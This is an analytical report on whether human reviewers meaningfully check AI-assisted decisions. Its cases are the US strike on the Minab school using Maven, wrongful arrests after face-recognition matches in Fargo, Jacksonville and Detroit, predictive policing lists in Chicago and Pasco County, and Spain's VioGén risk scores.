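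In the last days of February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening assault, and planners looked for strikes that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. The IRGC's navy was a high priority for Centcom. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with its old classification, along with other potential targets, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day.

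The next check should have come from specialists in civilian harm. The Pentagon expanded this work after a drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 killed ten civilians whom the military had misidentified. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes the Pentagon's 2022 programme, which called for mapping where civilians were and analysing the risks to them before an attack. The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. People with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and that Centcom's team went from ten people to one.

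No member of that team reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had been routine but never mandatory. The officials blamed both the cuts and a decision to leave the group out of planning, so even a fully staffed team might not have seen the target. They could not say whether a review would have exposed the error. Mapping the civilians around a target requires someone to look at the place as it is now, so it is a more promising check than rereading the file.

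Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds that Saturday morning, as parents hurried there to collect their children. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the school was "the intended point of impact", according to Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing*. If so, whoever approved the strike approved an attack on that building, and the missiles had not strayed from a legitimate target nearby.

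Bloomberg reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children, and O'Connor gives 156, including 120 children. The UN mission counted 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Earlier counts were higher. Iranian state media reported at least 175 in March, and Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) gave at least 165. Airwars has recorded the names and ages of the dead, including more than 100 schoolchildren, according to its *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*.

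### Several reviewers and one record

Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeteers (staff who develop targets), lawyers and commanders usually all handle a target before a crew launches a weapon. According to The New Indian Express, confidence that the Minab site was military stayed high through these stages.

Reviewers who all start from the same database entry tend to miss the same mistake. If five reviewers each had an independent 50% chance of noticing a wrong classification, only about 3% of wrong classifications would get past all five, but that assumes each reviewer looks at different evidence. A lawyer who reads "Revolutionary Guard facility" may correctly conclude that such a facility is a lawful target, and the commander then sees a target with legal clearance. Each approval makes the next reviewer more confident, although nobody has learned anything new about the building.

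By the counterfactual test, these approvals were nominal as a check for outdated classifications, unless somebody consulted evidence newer than the entry. They may have been demanding in other respects, such as the choice of weapon. The playground, which would have exposed the mistake, was visible to anyone on Google Earth.

American doctrine includes an optional step for this problem, called target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. According to The Decoder, a former senior intelligence official thought it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting for the first day of a new campaign. Centcom reviewed targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it carried out this step. If it did, the vetting missed a change that an analyst had noticed seven years earlier.

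Officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that some Centcom staff relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why they expected this. The belief could have done a lot of damage, because Maven used the record without checking it, and staff could have taken the absence of a warning as evidence that a target had been checked.

Palantir denies that Maven was at fault. A spokesperson said that the company was not responsible for the data or for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence that its software had failed. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data, but said that users of such tools often come to understand them differently from how the contract describes them. A contract may assign a check to the customer while the customer's staff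 believe the software does it, in which case nobody does it.

After the strike, Palantir built a function into Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags factors that would rule the target out. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some anomalies. This suggests that software could have helped, although one anonymous remark doesn't show how many errors the function misses. Staff had previously trusted a check that did not exist, and they may well trust this imperfect one too much.

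### Human error or machine error?

Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said in March that AI tools help staff sift data in seconds but that people will always have the final say on whether and when to fire. EconoTimes reported that David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Centcom, said on 23 October that he believed a human had made the final decision on Minab. The inquiry that could confirm this has not been published.

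They are probably right. Nobody in the reporting claims that Maven launched the missiles or approved the target. But every failure the officials describe, including the reviewers' confidence in a wrong record, could happen even with a human making the final decision. Cooper's assurance about who decided does not address the inquiry's reported findings about the information that person had.

Several former officials also blamed people. One told the Post not to assume that Maven or generative AI was involved, since the United States had kept target lists for Iran for decades and the site was probably already on one. An article in Lawfare argues that the problem lies with the Defense Department, not with the use of AI in the process. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He said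 the targeting career field had withered during two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to fill its jobs.

The older American record partly supports them. The Kabul strike in 2021 also rested on a misidentification. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon and State Department adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He added that AI which simply copies existing military tasks "can speed up that type of error". His explanation seems to fit Minab better than blaming the software or the staff alone. The wrong classification was a human failure that predated Maven's role in the war. Maven let a smaller staff move more entries from the same database towards a strike in less time, and some of those staff assumed that Maven had vetted the entries.

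The reporting lacks several facts that would sharpen this judgment. It does not establish whether Maven picked out the school or only ranked a site that planners had already selected, and it does not tie Claude to this target. The approving commander is unnamed, and it is not known how long each reviewer spent or which images they saw. Early accounts also disagreed about what the Americans thought the building was. One person told the Post that it was on the list as a factory, while another mentioned an arms depot in the same area.

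The government's public statements have not cleared this up. President Trump at first suggested that Iran might have hit the school, then said in July that nobody would ever be able to say what happened. Cooper told Congress in May that the school was "located on an active" IRGC cruise missile base, according to Common Dreams, although the wall had separated the two for about a decade. The Post noted that the school might still have had ties to the IRGC's navy, but cited experts who said that a school does not become a legitimate target by being next to a military compound, or even inside one. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime.

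Officials told Bloomberg in September that the inquiry had been nearly complete for several months. In October, advisers to Hegseth were planning to hold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November, according to *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times. The Pentagon said that the investigation was still under way. A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to hand over the report within 30 days of completion, but the 30 days would not begin while the Pentagon calls the work unfinished.

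### Did civilian harm rise when Maven arrived?

One strike cannot show whether Maven makes targeting better or worse overall. Shabibi tried to address that question with data from Somalia, where, according to Manson, the US military introduced Maven's computer vision in December 2017. American forces had already fought the armed group Al Shabaab there for a decade, and Airwars had recorded alleged US strikes throughout. The analysis compares the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a blog post, relays the figures, and the deaths per strike are calculated from them.

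| Alleged US strikes in Somalia | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. About 35 of the 54 additional deaths therefore correspond to the larger number of strikes, and about 19 to a higher toll per strike. Maven could still have contributed to the increase in strikes, since finding more targets could be one reason commanders ordered more of them.

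The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from one in seven (about nine of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153), but these numbers are small enough that chance alone could account for the rise. A 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 4 percentage points lower to 17 higher. The death tolls are minimum counts of reported harm, and a few very deadly strikes could change them considerably.

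Shortly before Maven arrived, Trump also loosened the rules for strikes by designating part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", where strikes no longer had to meet the earlier "near certainty" standard. Looser rules would probably lead to more strikes and more civilian deaths with or without AI. The analysis has no comparison country that got only the new rules or only Maven. It also cannot separate strikes that used Maven from those that did not, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which did.

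The Intercept published the work jointly with Airwars under the headline *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. The headline is accurate about the timing, but the article acknowledges that other factors contributed and that it is almost impossible to isolate the role of AI. The figures are evidence against claims that Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia, since civilian deaths there rose. They are much less useful for judging the strikes on Iran, because Maven was used in 2017 to find people and vehicles in drone video, while the Minab school reached the target list through a database entry.

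## How does a face-recognition match become a wrongful arrest?

When police wrongly arrest someone after a face search, the examiner, detective, witness, prosecutor and judge may all have relied on one photograph, which software selected because it resembled the image used in the search. Similarly, the people who approved the Minab strike reportedly relied on one outdated database entry.

### From a photograph to a candidate list

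Police usually run a one-to-many search, comparing an unidentified person's face with every photograph in a gallery, such as a collection of arrest or driving-licence photos. Unlocking a phone by face recognition is a one-to-one comparison, which only checks whether the face is the owner's.

An analyst submits an image, called the probe. The software finds the face in it, and a neural network converts the face into a template, a long list of numbers. Developers train the network so that two photographs of the same person produce similar lists. The software compares the probe's template with the template of every photograph in the gallery and gives each pair a similarity score. It then returns a candidate list, which contains either every photograph that scores above a threshold or a fixed number of the highest-scoring photographs. The score measures how close two templates are, not the probability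 that the photographs show the same person.

Suppose the gallery holds one photograph each of ten million people, and the false-match rate is one in a million. That rate is the chance that a photograph of someone other than the person in the probe scores above the threshold. On average, a search would return about ten innocent people above the threshold. The chance that it returns none is about one in 22,000.

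If the culprit is in the gallery and scores above the threshold, the list contains the culprit and ten innocent people, so a name picked at random has a 9% chance of being right. The ranking improves those odds, since a clear photograph of the culprit will often come first. If the culprit isn't in the gallery, all ten candidates are innocent, and the top one is only the closest lookalike. An analyst can't tell from the list alone whether the culprit is on it.

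A detective who hears "one in a million" may badly misjudge the evidence. The figure would be strong evidence if police had already suspected the man before the software matched him, but it is much weaker if the software found him by comparing the probe image with photos of ten million people.

Searching a larger gallery produces more false matches unless the match threshold is raised too. Clearview AI, an American company, has a database of billions of photographs scraped from the internet, KEYT reports. At a false-match rate of one in a million, searching a gallery of one billion different people would produce about 1,000 innocent candidates. Real rates also vary with image quality and with who is pictured. NIST, the US standards agency, found in 2019 that many algorithms produced more false matches for Black and Asian faces than for white ones.

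### How each check can inherit the error

A search examiner usually looks through the candidates first and forwards one or a few, though experiments have found that people often choose the wrong one.

After receiving a name, the detective may compare that person's other photographs with the footage, which feels like an independent check. An innocent person will probably pass because the software has already selected for resemblance. The detective learns something new from evidence unrelated to the face, such as where the person was that day.

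A line-up can make a false match look like eyewitness evidence. Police typically show a witness the suspect's photograph alongside photographs of about five other people, called fillers, who fit the general description. If the suspect came from a face search, he may be the closest lookalike in a gallery of millions, while the fillers are only roughly similar. An honest witness who remembers the culprit accurately will tend to pick the lookalike.

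The strength of an identification depends on how much more likely a witness is to choose the suspect if he is guilty than if he is innocent. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that witnesses pick a guilty suspect 60% of the time. If police found the suspect without face recognition, witnesses might pick him 10% of the time when he is innocent, so they are six times as likely to pick him if he is guilty. If face recognition found him, he probably resembles the culprit even if he is innocent. Witnesses might then pick him 50% of the time when he is innocent, so they are only 1.2 times as likely to pick him if he is guilty.

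If a candidate starts with a one-in-eleven chance of being the culprit, an identification of the stronger kind would raise that chance to about 38%, while with the lookalike it rises only to about 11%. Either way, the police file will record that a witness picked the suspect from a photographic line-up.

Jalil Richardson spent over 50 days in jail on a charge of stealing a vehicle, until he produced time sheets showing that he had been at work in North Carolina. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office in Florida defended the arrest, saying that calling it a "police AI misidentification" lacked context because the victim had chosen him from a photographic line-up, according to Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition*. If Richardson's photograph was in the line-up because of a face-recognition search, the victim's choice added much less evidence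 than the office implied.

A prosecutor then reads the detective's file, and a judge reads a sworn summary of it. The standard is probable cause, which is far below proof of guilt, and the suspect is normally not present to object. If the summary describes the match as an identification, or leaves out where the probe image came from, the prosecutor and judge are unlikely to notice.

### Angela Lipps

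In April and May 2025, a woman used stolen identities and fake identity cards to take money from several banks in and around Fargo, North Dakota. Angela Lipps, who lived about 1,200 miles away in Tennessee, spent more than five months in jail for these thefts, though she says she had never been to North Dakota. In September 2026 she sued the city of Fargo and one of its detectives, Lucas Heck, for $10 million. The account below comes mainly from news reports of her complaint and from public statements by the police.

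An investigator in West Fargo, a neighbouring city with its own police force, ran the search with Clearview, and the software returned one of Lipps's social media photographs. Lipps does not accuse Heck of running it, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026). Early reports, including Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026), describe the image searched as surveillance footage, but Lipps alleges that it was the photograph on a fake identity card the thief had used.

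Fargo's police chief at the time, Dave Zibolski, said in March 2026 that his detectives had "assumed wrongly" that West Fargo had submitted surveillance photos as well, according to FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother sues Fargo after being held in jail for 6 months*. He also said that the person pictured on a fake ID may not be the person carrying it. Even a perfect match would have identified only the face on the card, so the detectives needed separate evidence that the same woman had gone into the banks.

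According to the lawsuit, as described by Carmenaty (2026) in *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, detective over wrongful arrest*, Heck also received a result from North Dakota's state intelligence centre that suggested Lipps as a possible lead. This is hard to reconcile with Zibolski's statement that the surveillance photos had never gone to the state's system. If the state centre did search using the same card, two agencies would have appeared to agree while both depended on the same photograph.

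Heck reportedly compared the surveillance video with Lipps's driving licence and social media photos. According to PPC Land's *AI facial recognition locked up the wrong woman for 5 months*, a detective wrote in court documents that Lipps appeared to match the suspect in facial features, body type and hairstyle. The facial resemblance did not corroborate the software's match, because the software had returned her photograph for that resemblance. Body type might have corroborated it, but Lipps alleges that the woman in the video had a different build and lacked the tattoo that Lipps has on her neck.

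She also alleges that Heck never looked at the financial or travel records that placed her in Tennessee and never showed her photograph to the bank tellers, according to WRGA's *Grandmother sues after alleged AI facial recognition error* (2026). The photograph might not have cleared her, for the reasons given above, but a teller who had seen the thief up close could have noticed a missing tattoo. Nathan Freed Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil-rights group, told A&E that police had the thief's fingerprints and DNA. He said officers should treat a match like an anonymous tip and try to confirm it or rule it out.

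Prosecutors charged Lipps with eight felonies, and a judge issued a nationwide warrant. In March 2026, Zibolski defended the case by saying that the state's attorney had reviewed the investigation, and that the judge had found probable cause and authorised extradition, "which doesn't happen in every case" (quoted in Coen, 2026, *Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective*). But nothing in his account indicates that either of them had evidence beyond what the detectives supplied, so their approval doesn't show that anyone had tested the match.

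US marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint on 14 July 2025 while she was looking after a neighbour's children. She spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail. The match may not have been the only reason she was held that long, because ABC News reports that the authorities were also resolving alleged probation violations from earlier, unrelated offences. She then spent another eight weeks in a Fargo jail because she could not pay a $100,000 bond.

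According to the police timeline Coen published, Fargo's detectives learned only on 5 December that Lipps was in custody. On 12 December her lawyer told prosecutors about evidence that might clear her, and on 19 December, 158 days after her arrest, a detective interviewed her. The case had passed every earlier check, but prosecutors dropped the charges on Christmas Eve because her bank records showed she had been in Tennessee. Lipps says she left jail in freezing weather with four cents and no winter coat, and that she had lost her home and car while she was inside.

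Chief Zibolski at first said he believed no mistakes had been made, according to WDAY Radio's *Chief Zibolski believes no mistakes were made in the Angela Lipps investigation*. He acknowledged "investigative errors" at a press conference on 24 March 2026. The department has not formally cleared Lipps, though. In its timeline, it calls the evidence of her involvement "not definitive", and her lawyer said the city had refused to admit specifically that she took no part in the thefts, according to Ratanpal (2026), in *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*.

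In their formal answer to the lawsuit, the city and Heck deny that they broke the law, that Heck presented Lipps as positively identified, and that he failed to investigate further. They say investigators used face recognition alongside other methods, but acknowledge that the department had no written policy on the technology and gave no in-house training in it, according to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*. By December 2026 the city had asked the judge to dismiss the case permanently, Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026) reports. Heck's sworn statement to the judge would probably show how he described the match.

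### Why West Fargo did not charge her

West Fargo police were investigating a separate theft, apparently by the same woman, and had the same match, but they charged nobody. The department told MPR News (2026) that its detectives "did not have enough evidence to charge any person of interest". Lipps alleges that they declined because nothing corroborated the match, and she quotes a West Fargo captain who called face recognition "close to a last-ditch effort".

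Both forces had a human in the loop and received the same recommendation. According to the complaint, West Fargo let only specially trained officers use the tool and prohibited arrests based solely on a match, while Fargo had no rules. This is some evidence that training and a clear ban help people refuse to act on a match alone. But the comparison isn't controlled. Fargo had more thefts to investigate and may have had other evidence that it considered relevant. West Fargo also lost little by waiting, since it could pass the lead to Fargo and leave the decision there.

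The lead's warnings may not have reached Fargo's detectives, who reportedly did not know which photograph West Fargo's investigators had searched. Zibolski said that his department's executives had been unaware of West Fargo's system and would not have allowed its use. But West Fargo says it had received "numerous requests" from Fargo to use the system, according to Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*. If both accounts are true, Fargo's detectives were relying on a tool that their own chiefs did not supervise.

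Fargo has since issued a temporary directive that banned detectives from using other departments' systems and required a unit commander to approve a case before any search, according to Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026). Zibolski said that a commander might also suggest further steps before a case goes to prosecutors. A review at that stage would do more to prevent another case like Lipps's, because a commander who approves a search in advance can't know whether the result will be right.

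Fargo Police Department's new policy, *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026), treats results as investigative leads, which justify further inquiry but not an arrest. It allows searches for unknown suspects only in felonies and serious misdemeanours, after other attempts at identification have failed. This protects privacy by limiting the number of searches, but it also means that matches will tend to arrive when detectives have little other evidence and a lead is most tempting to accept and hardest to check.

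### Robert Dillon

In November 2023, a man tried to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. Robert Dillon lived more than 300 miles away and says he had never been to the town. In his lawsuit, filed in June 2026 with the ACLU's help, he alleges that police submitted poor-quality surveillance images to a face-search system and that it rated his photograph "a 93% match". The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office runs the system, which other Florida police agencies can also use.

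Dillon alleges that the lead investigator treated this result as a near-certain identification and applied for a warrant without mentioning evidence that would have cleared him. The suspect was said to be a regular customer at the restaurant, which was unlikely for Dillon, who lived 300 miles away. The investigator could have considered this without any technical knowledge of the software. According to the lawsuit, the investigator instead "built a case to confirm" the match. In December 2023, Dillon denied any involvement, but officers arrested him the following August. He spent a night in jail, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

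If the reported 93% was a similarity score, it did not mean a 7% chance of error, though it is easy to misread that way. To estimate how many innocent people in the gallery would have scored as high, an investigator would need to know the gallery's size and how often strangers reached that score on images as poor as these.

The Pinellas sheriff's office responded that face-recognition results are "never 'matches'" and that its training makes this clear, according to ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement* (2026). It said the Jacksonville Beach officer was wrong to find probable cause solely because Dillon's photograph had come up, and that liability lay entirely with any officer who did so. Jacksonville Beach police and the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, which Dillon is also suing, declined to comment on the case.

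Pinellas therefore agrees with part of Dillon's account, although it is also a defendant and benefits from blaming the officer. It denies Dillon's claim that it failed to train users. They disagree over whether a system's operator has done enough by telling people not to rely on the results, or must also make sure that they don't.

### Robert Williams and the Detroit settlement

The best-known American case began in 2018, when someone stole about $3,800 worth of watches from a Detroit shop. The Michigan State Police ran a still from the security video through their face-recognition software, and an examiner picked out an old driving-licence photo of Robert Williams, a Black man from a Detroit suburb. In their report, the State Police told Detroit police that the match was an investigative lead and not probable cause for arrest.

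A detective put Williams's photograph in a six-person line-up and showed it to a security contractor for the shop. She had seen only the video of the theft, so asking her to choose was close to repeating the computer's search by eye, with most of the other lookalikes removed. She chose Williams, which helped police to obtain a warrant. In January 2020 officers arrested him outside his home in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. During questioning he held the image of the thief next to his own face to show that they were different men.

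James Craig, then Detroit's police chief, said later that year that the technology would misidentify people about 96% of the time if officers used it alone. That was a rough estimate, but it is close to the 91% in the invented example of eleven candidates. Police leadership apparently knew that most leads would be wrong, so an officer who accepted one without checking should have expected to be mistaken.

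Williams sued, and the city settled in June 2024 for $300,000 and binding rules. Police may not arrest anyone based solely on a face-recognition result or on a line-up that directly follows one. Before they put someone identified by a search into a line-up, they need independent and reliable evidence linking that person to the crime. The city agreed to train officers in the technology's risks, including its higher error rate for people of colour, and to audit every case since 2017 in which police had used face recognition to obtain a warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

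The rule on line-ups is the most valuable part. A ban on arrests based "solely" on a match would not have helped Williams, because police could say they also had a witness. The line-up rule leaves a smaller gap, because officers still have to judge what counts as independent evidence. A detective who compares a candidate's photographs with the footage, as Fargo police reportedly did, may sincerely think the comparison is independent evidence.

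Detroit has had too few reported wrongful arrests to show whether the settlement has reduced them. Three cases were widely reported between 2019 and early 2023. In the last, police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking after a face-recognition search and a line-up that used an old photograph of her. At that rate, two years would pass without a new case about one time in five even if the settlement had no effect. A better test would count how many warrants following a search cited evidence unrelated to the suspect's face, before and after June 2024.

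### How often police skip corroboration

A January 2025 Washington Post investigation found that, of 23 American police departments with detailed enough records, 15 departments in 12 states had arrested people after a software match, with no independent evidence connecting them to the crime. Most of these departments had rules requiring corroboration. In one report, an officer called an uncorroborated result a "100% match". The newspaper also examined eight known wrongful arrests and concluded that police could probably have ruled out most of the suspects by taking basic steps such as checking alibis or comparing tattoos.

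The 15 in 23 is a share of departments, so it does not mean that two-thirds of arrests lacked corroboration. A single uncorroborated arrest would be enough to put a department among the 15, and some of the people arrested may have been guilty. Departments that keep detailed records may also be more careful than the rest, which would make the true share of departments higher. The finding still shows that a written rule often fails to produce the check it requires, which weakens any defence that relies on the policy alone.

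The number of known wrongful arrests has grown slowly. Common Dreams reported at least 15 in June 2026. In September, Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a research group at New York University, put the number at 16 or more, according to Attack of the Fanboy, a website that summarised her comments to Fox News. These numbers are minimums, because a case becomes known only if the arrested person learns that police used the software. Wessler says officers sometimes deliberately keep it out of their notes. Someone who pleads guilty to avoid a long wait in jail may never find out. Zibolski said he did not know about the Lipps case until shortly before he was interviewed about it, though his own department had sought the charges.

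No one can turn the count into an error rate either, because there is no national total of searches or of the arrests that followed them. So we can't conclude from 16 cases that wrongful arrests are extremely rare or that most arrests after a search are mistaken.

### Immigration agents and British police

US immigration agents use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people in the street and search for their faces in government records. In October 2025 Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, said officials had told the committee that they treated an apparent match as a "definitive" determination of a person's status. He said agents could disregard a birth certificate showing American citizenship. This is one politician's account of what officials said. It is hard to reconcile with the Department of Homeland Security's general ban on relying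 solely on AI for arrests, unless officials had waived the ban or decided that the agent's own involvement was enough to satisfy it.

If the account is accurate, the agent's instructions make approval a formality, because they allow the agent to ignore a birth certificate, which is independent evidence that could expose a false match. In Fargo, by contrast, nobody is known to have told detectives to disregard evidence that would clear a suspect.

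A British case from early 2026 resembles the American ones. The Guardian reported that police had arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer, at home in Southampton for a burglary in Milton Keynes, a city he said he had never visited. Police released him after several hours in custody. Thames Valley Police reportedly said the arrest was based on officers' own visual comparison after the software had produced a match. By the reasoning above, that comparison was a weak check, because the software had selected Choudhury for his resemblance to the burglar.

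These weak checks harm some groups more than others. Tests published in December 2025 examined the software that British police forces use to search their national database. At one of its lower thresholds, searches wrongly returned a candidate 0.04% of the time for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. An officer who accepts every plausible face will therefore pass on many more false matches for Black and Asian people than for white people, even if he treats every candidate the same way.

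## Do police officers follow what prediction and alert software tells them?

Besides face search, which starts from a reported crime, police forces use software that estimates where crime will happen, who will be involved or which victim is in most danger, and software that scans camera footage for guns. Officers have responded to these tools very differently. In one Florida county, deputies kept returning to the homes of people an algorithm had listed, while police in a New Jersey city said they seldom used their software's predictions.

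| Tool | What the software outputs | What an officer decides | Record of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place-based prediction | A type of crime, a place and a time | Whether to patrol there, and whom to stop | Almost none |
| List of people | A name with a score or rank | Whether to visit, watch or investigate the person | Usually only a record of the visit or arrest |
| Victim-risk score | A level of danger | Whether to change the level, and what protection to give | The level kept or changed |
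| Live alert | An image of a possible threat | Whether to validate or cancel it, and whether to send police | The validation or cancellation |

An auditor could calculate an approval rate only for victim-risk scores and live alerts. An officer who knocks on the door of someone with a high score has acted on a recommendation without signing an approval.

### Lists of people in Chicago and Pasco County

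In 2012 the Chicago Police Department collected data on everyone arrested in the previous four years and used it to score people's risk of involvement in violence. One version of the model covered 398,684 people, according to Filter's *The Lessons of Chicago’s Disastrous “Crime Prediction” Experiment*, a critical magazine article. The score on this Strategic Subject List estimated a person's chance of becoming a "party to violence", which meant either the victim or the offender in a shooting, according to the city's inspector general in *The Chicago Police Department’s Former Predictive Risk Models* (2020). The score did not distinguish likely victims from likely offenders, so officers had to work out whether a person with a high score needed protecting or investigating.

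A list this long also contains very few future killers. Chicago had 773 homicides in 2016. Even if every victim and every killer had been a different person on the list, they would have made up only 0.4% of it. Counting non-fatal shootings would raise that share, and people with the highest scores may have been at much greater risk than the rest, but being on the list was weak evidence that someone would shoot or be shot.

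Chicago police and outreach workers visited people with high scores to warn them and offer help, through a programme called "custom notification". The scores also appeared in arrest records, and police used them to pick people for targeted busts, according to KSL's *Chicago police end effort to predict gun offenders, victims*. The Chicago Sun-Times found in 2017 that the list included people who had never faced charges for a violent crime or illegal gun possession.

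The department stopped using the model on 1 November 2019. In *OIG Releases Advisory on the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models*, the inspector general's office said that the scores were unreliable, that the department had not trained officers properly, and that controls on access to the results were weak. Poor training makes it more likely that officers took a score at face value, but it doesn't show how often they did. To find out, an auditor would need to know which officers had looked up a score before an arrest and what else they knew about the person.

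Pasco County, north of Tampa, provides much clearer evidence of what officers did with a list. The sheriff's office used an algorithm to pick out "prolific offenders", and deputies visited them at home. Under programme documents, schoolchildren also counted as "at risk" if they got one D in a semester, had three or four absences in a quarter, or had been the victim of a personal crime, according to Techdirt's *Florida Sheriff’s Office Agrees To End ‘Predictive Policing’ Program*.

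Robert Jones, whose son was a target, said the sheriff's office visited his home hundreds of times between May 2015 and May 2016. FOX 13's *Pasco Sheriff’s Office settles lawsuit over controversial data-driven policing program* reports that deputies arrested his son 16 times and Jones six times. The Institute for Justice (2021), the law firm that represented him and three other residents, said deputies wrote tickets for missing house numbers or overgrown grass when families did not cooperate. It quoted a former deputy who said deputies were ordered to "make their lives miserable until they move or sue".

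Deputies with those orders had no reason to ask whether a listed teenager was likely to commit a crime. By the counterfactual test, their acceptance of the list was nominal, although their superiors had decided how to treat the people on it. The Institute for Justice (2025) also cites a performance review in which a deputy boasted of issuing so many citations to one mother that she lost her home. If deputies expected credit for this, refusing a visit would have been bad for their careers.

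The visits could also make the list look accurate. A deputy who visits every week will find more minor offences than one who never visits, and if the algorithm counts the resulting arrests, the person's score goes up. Rob Johnson, a lawyer for the families, called Pasco's algorithm "a glorified Excel spreadsheet", but this can happen even with simple software.

No judge had to approve the visits, because American police, like any member of the public, may knock on a door without a warrant, but that permission has limits. Wilson's *Case Closed* (2024) reports that the sheriff settled on the eve of a trial in December 2024, admitted that the programme had violated the Constitution and promised never to revive it. One of the admitted violations concerned the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches. A sheriffs' risk-management fund paid the residents $105,000, according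 to 101.5 The Vibe's *Pasco County Sheriff’s Office Settles Predictive Policing Case*.

The sheriff's office seemed to concede little, saying it would "never apologize for keeping our community safe", according to Reason's *Pasco County Sheriff Will End Predictive Policing Program To Settle Lawsuit* (2024). It had already told the court in 2023 that it was phasing out the list. In a separate case, a Florida appeals court ruled that the office had broken state law by withholding records of the programme, according to Southern Legal Counsel, which led that lawsuit.

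### Spain's risk score for abused women

In Chicago and Pasco County, the danger was that a high score could bring police to a person's door. Spain's VioGén system, launched in 2007, scores women who have reported abuse by a current or former partner, so a wrongly low score can leave a victim unprotected. Officers question the woman and enter her answers, and the software returns a level from no risk to extreme risk.

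The officer then chooses protective measures for that level. At the lowest levels, police occasionally check on the woman discreetly. At the highest, they may give her an alarm button, track the aggressor's movements or guard her house, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*.

Officers using VioGén can raise the risk level by hand, but reportedly leave the software's result unchanged about 95% of the time. AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decisions, traces that figure to a 2014 study. Eticas published the same figure in *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, after an external audit that it decided to carry out in 2021. Spanish officials repeated it to The New York Times for a 2024 story, which The Star republished as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her*. Either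 officers' habits barely changed in ten years, or later accounts repeated the old figure.

Even if the figure is current, a high approval rate alone doesn't establish that officers rubber-stamp the scores, because they influence the result before the software calculates it. An officer who believes a woman is in danger can press her on an evasive answer or record an ambiguous one as serious, and the score may then need no correction. The Basque police use a separate 20-question score but have to ask only 12 of the questions, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Basque Country*, so the officer's choice of questions may matter there too.

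An officer's judgment is most valuable when a woman's answers to the questionnaire are misleading. If she is frightened, she may play down the violence, and the software will then give her a low score. An officer who has seen her injuries or spoken to a neighbour has evidence that the questionnaire lacks. The woman could also object to a score that seemed wrong, but only 35% of the women Eticas interviewed knew their score.

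The Times reported that, since 2007, partners or former partners had killed at least 247 women whom VioGén had assessed. A judicial review examined 98 of these killings, and in 55 of them the software had rated the woman's risk as negligible or low. Whether women with these ratings were in less danger than the others depends on how common the ratings were among all the women assessed. If 90% had them (an invented figure), the remaining 10% would have suffered 43 of the 98 killings, and each of them would have been about seven times as likely to be killed. If only 56% had them, both groups would have been killed at about the same rate.

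The comparison is also difficult because police guard women with high scores more closely. This presumably prevents some attacks, so the number of killings in that group understates the danger those women faced.

Women with low scores still faced enough risk to justify a second look. According to Spain's Interior Ministry, about 8% of the women whom the algorithm rated at negligible risk and 14% of those it rated at low risk reported further harm. Suppose officers see 100 women with a low rating, 14 of whom will be harmed again, and raise the level for five. Even if they choose perfectly, nine of the 14 keep a low rating. If they choose at random, they will catch fewer than one of the 14 on average. The value of their review therefore depends on how often they raise low scores and whether they pick the right women, and the overall 95% agreement rate doesn't measure either.

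Juan José López Ossorio, a psychologist who has worked on VioGén since its early years, told Australia's ABC News that risk changes over time and that all the institutions involved need to improve, not only the risk tool. His point about changing risk is a fair defence of a score that was accurate when it was given but out of date a month later. It is also a reason for officers not to treat the first score as final.

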